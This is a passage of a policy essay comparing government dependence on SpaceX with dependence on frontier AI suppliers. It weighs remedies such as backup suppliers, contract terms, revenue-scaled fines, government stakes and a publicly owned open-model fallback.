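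Dependence could also do more damage in AI. When SpaceX became hard to replace, NASA and the Pentagon lost bargaining power as customers, but the FAA could still ground its rockets. In AI, the government uses its purchases partly as a substitute for regulation. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the government shapes the industry by "selecting which vendors participate". TechTarget questions whether the voluntary reviews are really voluntary for companies that want federal contracts. If one AI company became indispensable, the government would lose this leverage and would have no licensing agency to fall back on.

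A dispute over Ukraine suggests the Pentagon may already be more lenient with a supplier it needs. In October 2026 SpaceX restricted Starlink and its military version, Starshield, for more than a week, which made it harder for Ukraine to shoot down Russian drones. Galloway (2026) reports in *Nationalize SpaceX* that Musk blamed Ukraine for breaking Starlink's terms of service and said Washington controlled Starshield. An unnamed US official told The Economist that the restrictions had bypassed the Pentagon.

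The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly because it feared the company might withhold its product. There is no public sign that it considered the same label for SpaceX, which did restrict a military service. Dependence would explain the difference, since the Pentagon could replace Claude but not Starshield. Politics could also explain it. Meyerson (2026), in *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk acted either with Trump or before Trump backed the decision. The cases also differ in whom they affected, since SpaceX's restrictions affected Ukraine's forces and Anthropic's limits applied to America's.

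### The case against it

The government has so far been readier to punish an AI supplier than to spare one. It threatened, banned and blacklisted Anthropic within a few days, and three months later forced two of the company's models offline. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) describes the original disagreement as ordinary bargaining, in which a company sets its terms and the Pentagon chooses another supplier if it dislikes them. Hegseth went well beyond choosing another supplier. When officials can easily replace a supplier, the greater danger may be that they punish it for disagreeing.

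The FAA grounded the Falcon 9 even though NASA relied on it, so an agency that can choose among several AI models should find it easier to act.

The Justice Department's attempt to end the pollution lawsuit over Grok's power supply is an important exception. The number of turbines had grown to 57 by June, according to Techdirt. The case suggests that officials can claim to need a supplier even when they have alternatives, so having more suppliers may not prevent special treatment.

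### SpaceX and the East India Company

*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, compares SpaceX with the companies that carried European power overseas between about 1570 and 1860. It argues that SpaceX, like those companies, serves its government while pursuing profit, works where law is weak and gains from rivalry between states. Britain chartered the East India Company partly to stop the Dutch from controlling the spice trade. The Company came to govern much of India, and Britain took direct control only in 1858.

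Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that SpaceX's share of all mass launched into orbit rose from less than 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. They estimate that the British company carried at most about 72 per cent of the 1820s shipping they use for comparison. They put SpaceX's share of US mass to orbit at 94 per cent, which the Bennett School of Public Policy press release wrongly calls a share of launches.

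These figures overstate how much others depend on SpaceX, because 72 per cent of its launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. The paper argues persuasively that Starlink helped SpaceX build its monopoly, since a captive customer lets it launch often and cheaply.

The comparison has other limits. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no inhabitants to conquer or tax, but reply that their argument concerns how companies gain power over governments, which does not require a conquered population. A more serious objection is that SpaceX launches from American soil under an American licence. *SpaceX Is the New East India Company*, a newspaper article by Terzi and Marcuzzi (2026), describes the company as "operating beyond the reach of any sovereign". This exaggerates, since the FAA has repeatedly grounded its rockets. The description fits Starlink's role in foreign wars better.

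Marcuzzi and Terzi expect governments to hold back from regulating companies that help them compete with rival states. The FAA's rising fines up to 2024 do not fit this prediction, but the looser launch rules of 2025 and 2026 fit better.

The paper says only that the same forces may apply to AI, but Mukunda and Herbst take the comparison further. Mukunda points out that the East India Company had an army of about 260,000, while its modern counterparts seek influence through spending on elections and seats beside world leaders. He concedes that no company yet has a monopoly in AI. AI companies also depend on large data centres that governments can reach, and the June order took two models offline overnight. The point that carries over best is that rivalry with another country makes leniency look prudent.

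### Paying for a second source

Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that any government will deliberately weaken a national champion, so they propose ways to reduce dependence without making the company less competitive: conditions in contracts, backup suppliers, a government representative on the board, a minority stake and joint buying with allies. Based on the launch record, a working backup supplier looks the most useful of these and a minority stake the least useful.

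A second source lets a regulator ground one company while another does the work, but it costs money even when the government never needs it. If SpaceX had flown all 54 missions in the Space Force's April 2025 award at its own average price, they would have cost about $11.4 billion. The Space Force agreed to pay $13.7 billion, so using other suppliers added about $2.3 billion. This estimate is rough because some missions are harder than others.

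NASA clearly benefited from paying Blue Origin to develop a lunar lander, since it could threaten to use the company when SpaceX fell behind. But Starliner, Vulcan and New Glenn have not yet given the government a dependable alternative. Small payments would hardly help to keep a rocket factory open. For example, Space Odyssey Hub's *SpaceX Government Contracts Risk Analysis 2026* (2026) reports that ULA and Blue Origin each received $1.5 million for an assessment of their capabilities in a programme for simpler military launches.

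Backup AI models should be much cheaper than backup launch providers, because private customers already pay for most of the development. An agency could run a tenth of its real work on a second model and regularly practise moving the rest. The Pentagon had no backup when Google left Project Maven, an earlier programme for analysing drone footage, and some work had to start again, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*.

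A backup must also be independent of the product it replaces. A long Falcon 9 grounding in 2025, for example, would have stopped both of NASA's cargo craft. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, so an agency that uses Claude as a backup for Grok should check that the two models do not run in the same company's data centres.

Countries without frontier developers have a harder problem. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the June order took effect faster than any government could buy a replacement. Joint buying would give smaller countries more bargaining power, but it would not protect them from another American export order. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) recommends open-source AI as one way to keep more options. A government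 that has downloaded a model can keep running it after the developer or Washington cuts off access.

### Writing conditions into contracts

A buyer can require a supplier to share data, use open standards or give notice before it withdraws a product. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare this with the renewal of the old companies' charters, when governments could demand concessions. Suppliers will usually charge more under these terms, and some will refuse them.

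The launch record suggests that timing matters most. NASA had more bargaining power in 2006, when SpaceX needed its money, than the Pentagon had in 2026, when SpaceX could turn down missions. A Senate defence bill for fiscal year 2027 revisits the government's rights to contractors' technical data and software, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). Those rights would have been easier to obtain before the government depended on the product.

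Agencies still have that chance with AI. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) reports that official buying guidance increasingly calls for rollback rights, which let a customer return to an earlier version if an update causes trouble. The paper adds that such terms are not enough and that the military should also design its systems so it can replace the model inside them. Both measures would reduce a supplier's power to change a product after delivery, the danger that persuaded the appeals court in Anthropic's case.

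But contracts are a poor substitute for public rules. They protect the customer, who may want fewer safeguards than the public does, as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic showed. One condition that would help the public is prompt reporting of serious incidents to a regulator, even if they did not affect the agency that bought the model.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

An agency with no duty to promote an industry should find it easier to say no to the companies in it. Separating regulation from promotion costs money for new staff, and the regulator may lose touch with the engineers it needs. DeFazio's proposal to end the FAA's dual mandate for launch was not adopted, so there is no direct evidence from launch regulation on whether separation works.

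Taking away a regulator's duty to promote an industry does not give it the expertise to check a company's work. Congress ended the FAA's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. The agency still let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX, and two crashes of that aircraft killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

A separate regulator also needs real power, which the California Coastal Commission lacked at Vandenberg.

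With AI, the government is combining the roles of customer and overseer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA makes the final decision on which models fall under the voluntary reviews. The NSA has the necessary experts, but it is also reportedly one of Anthropic's customers. It could keep doing the technical tests while an agency that does not buy the models decides how to act on the results. That division would be a reasonable first step even before Congress creates a licence.

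### Scaling fines to revenue

The FAA's fines are usually too small to deter SpaceX, but linking the maximum fine to revenue could change that. At 3 per cent of annual revenue, the maximum would have been about $560 million in 2025. A fine that large would be far too high for a skipped readiness poll, so the amount would also have to reflect the danger of the violation.

The European Union already bases maximum fines on revenue. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models, and its data protection law allows up to 4 per cent. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the data protection law in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed, and a new agreement between the EU and the United States soon gave companies a legal way to make such transfers. The case shows that a regulator will impose a very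 large fine, but is weak evidence that such fines change behaviour.

The maximum fines for AI companies in the United States are tiny by comparison. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Larger fines would help only where the law imposes a duty that the company could violate. They could also make dependence matter more, because officials would hesitate to ruin a supplier they need. For such a supplier, the power to briefly suspend one product may be a more credible threat than an enormous fine.

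### A government board seat or stake

A government director on a company's board would learn about risky plans early, and a government shareholding could come with a veto over certain decisions. As a precedent for the board seat, Marcuzzi and Terzi cite a 1773 law that put a government-appointed Governor-General in charge of the East India Company's territories. For the shareholding, they cite the French and Portuguese crowns, which owned shares in their countries' trading companies.

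The paper's own history of the East India Company gives reasons for doubt. Britain did not take control of the Company's territories until 85 years after the 1773 law. The paper also records that nearly a quarter of members of Parliament once owned Company shares, and that Parliament voted against bringing the Company under state control. A government that owned part of SpaceX or Anthropic would likewise lose money when its regulators punished the company, which would give it a new reason to be lenient.

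Such deals are no longer unusual. Galloway counts federal agreements for stakes in 41 companies since June 2025, including 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. The government also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, so the company needs the president's approval for decisions such as moving its headquarters. A similar veto could stop a supplier from abruptly cutting off a military service, but it would also give the president a new way to reward or punish the company.

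A single director would have little effect at SpaceX, where Musk can outvote all the other shareholders. The Bulwark (2026) argues that his control exposes every customer to "the personal whim of a single owner". In AI, the price of a stake would be another obstacle. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Herbst, so a stake the size of the government's in Intel would have been worth about $96 billion. The government could pay for backups and hire inspectors for far less.

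### A publicly owned fallback

Meyerson and Galloway call for nationalising SpaceX. Meyerson blames the company's power on decades of contracting out work that the government once did itself. Public ownership would end Musk's control of military communications. But a rocket that the government owns and launches for itself needs no FAA licence, so nationalisation could also leave many flights without an outside regulator.

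NASA's Space Launch System shows how expensive a public alternative can be. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of its first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. A fallback is also useful only if it can do the same job soon enough, and the Space Launch System flies far too rarely to take over the Falcon 9's work.

A government-owned frontier AI developer would face similar trouble. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard points out that researchers who left after a takeover would take their tacit knowledge, or practical skill, with them. A gentler plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would gradually bring the largest projects into a partnership between allied governments and companies. According to the paper, the partnership should improve security and safety, but it would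 be more bureaucratic and might reduce the number of leading projects from about four to one. Having only one would create the same dependence that has caused trouble in space launch.

It would make more sense for the government to keep an open model on its own computers as a modest fallback, adapt it for essential tasks and test it every few months. The model would probably perform worse than the best commercial ones, but it would only have to keep those tasks going while an agency moved to another supplier.
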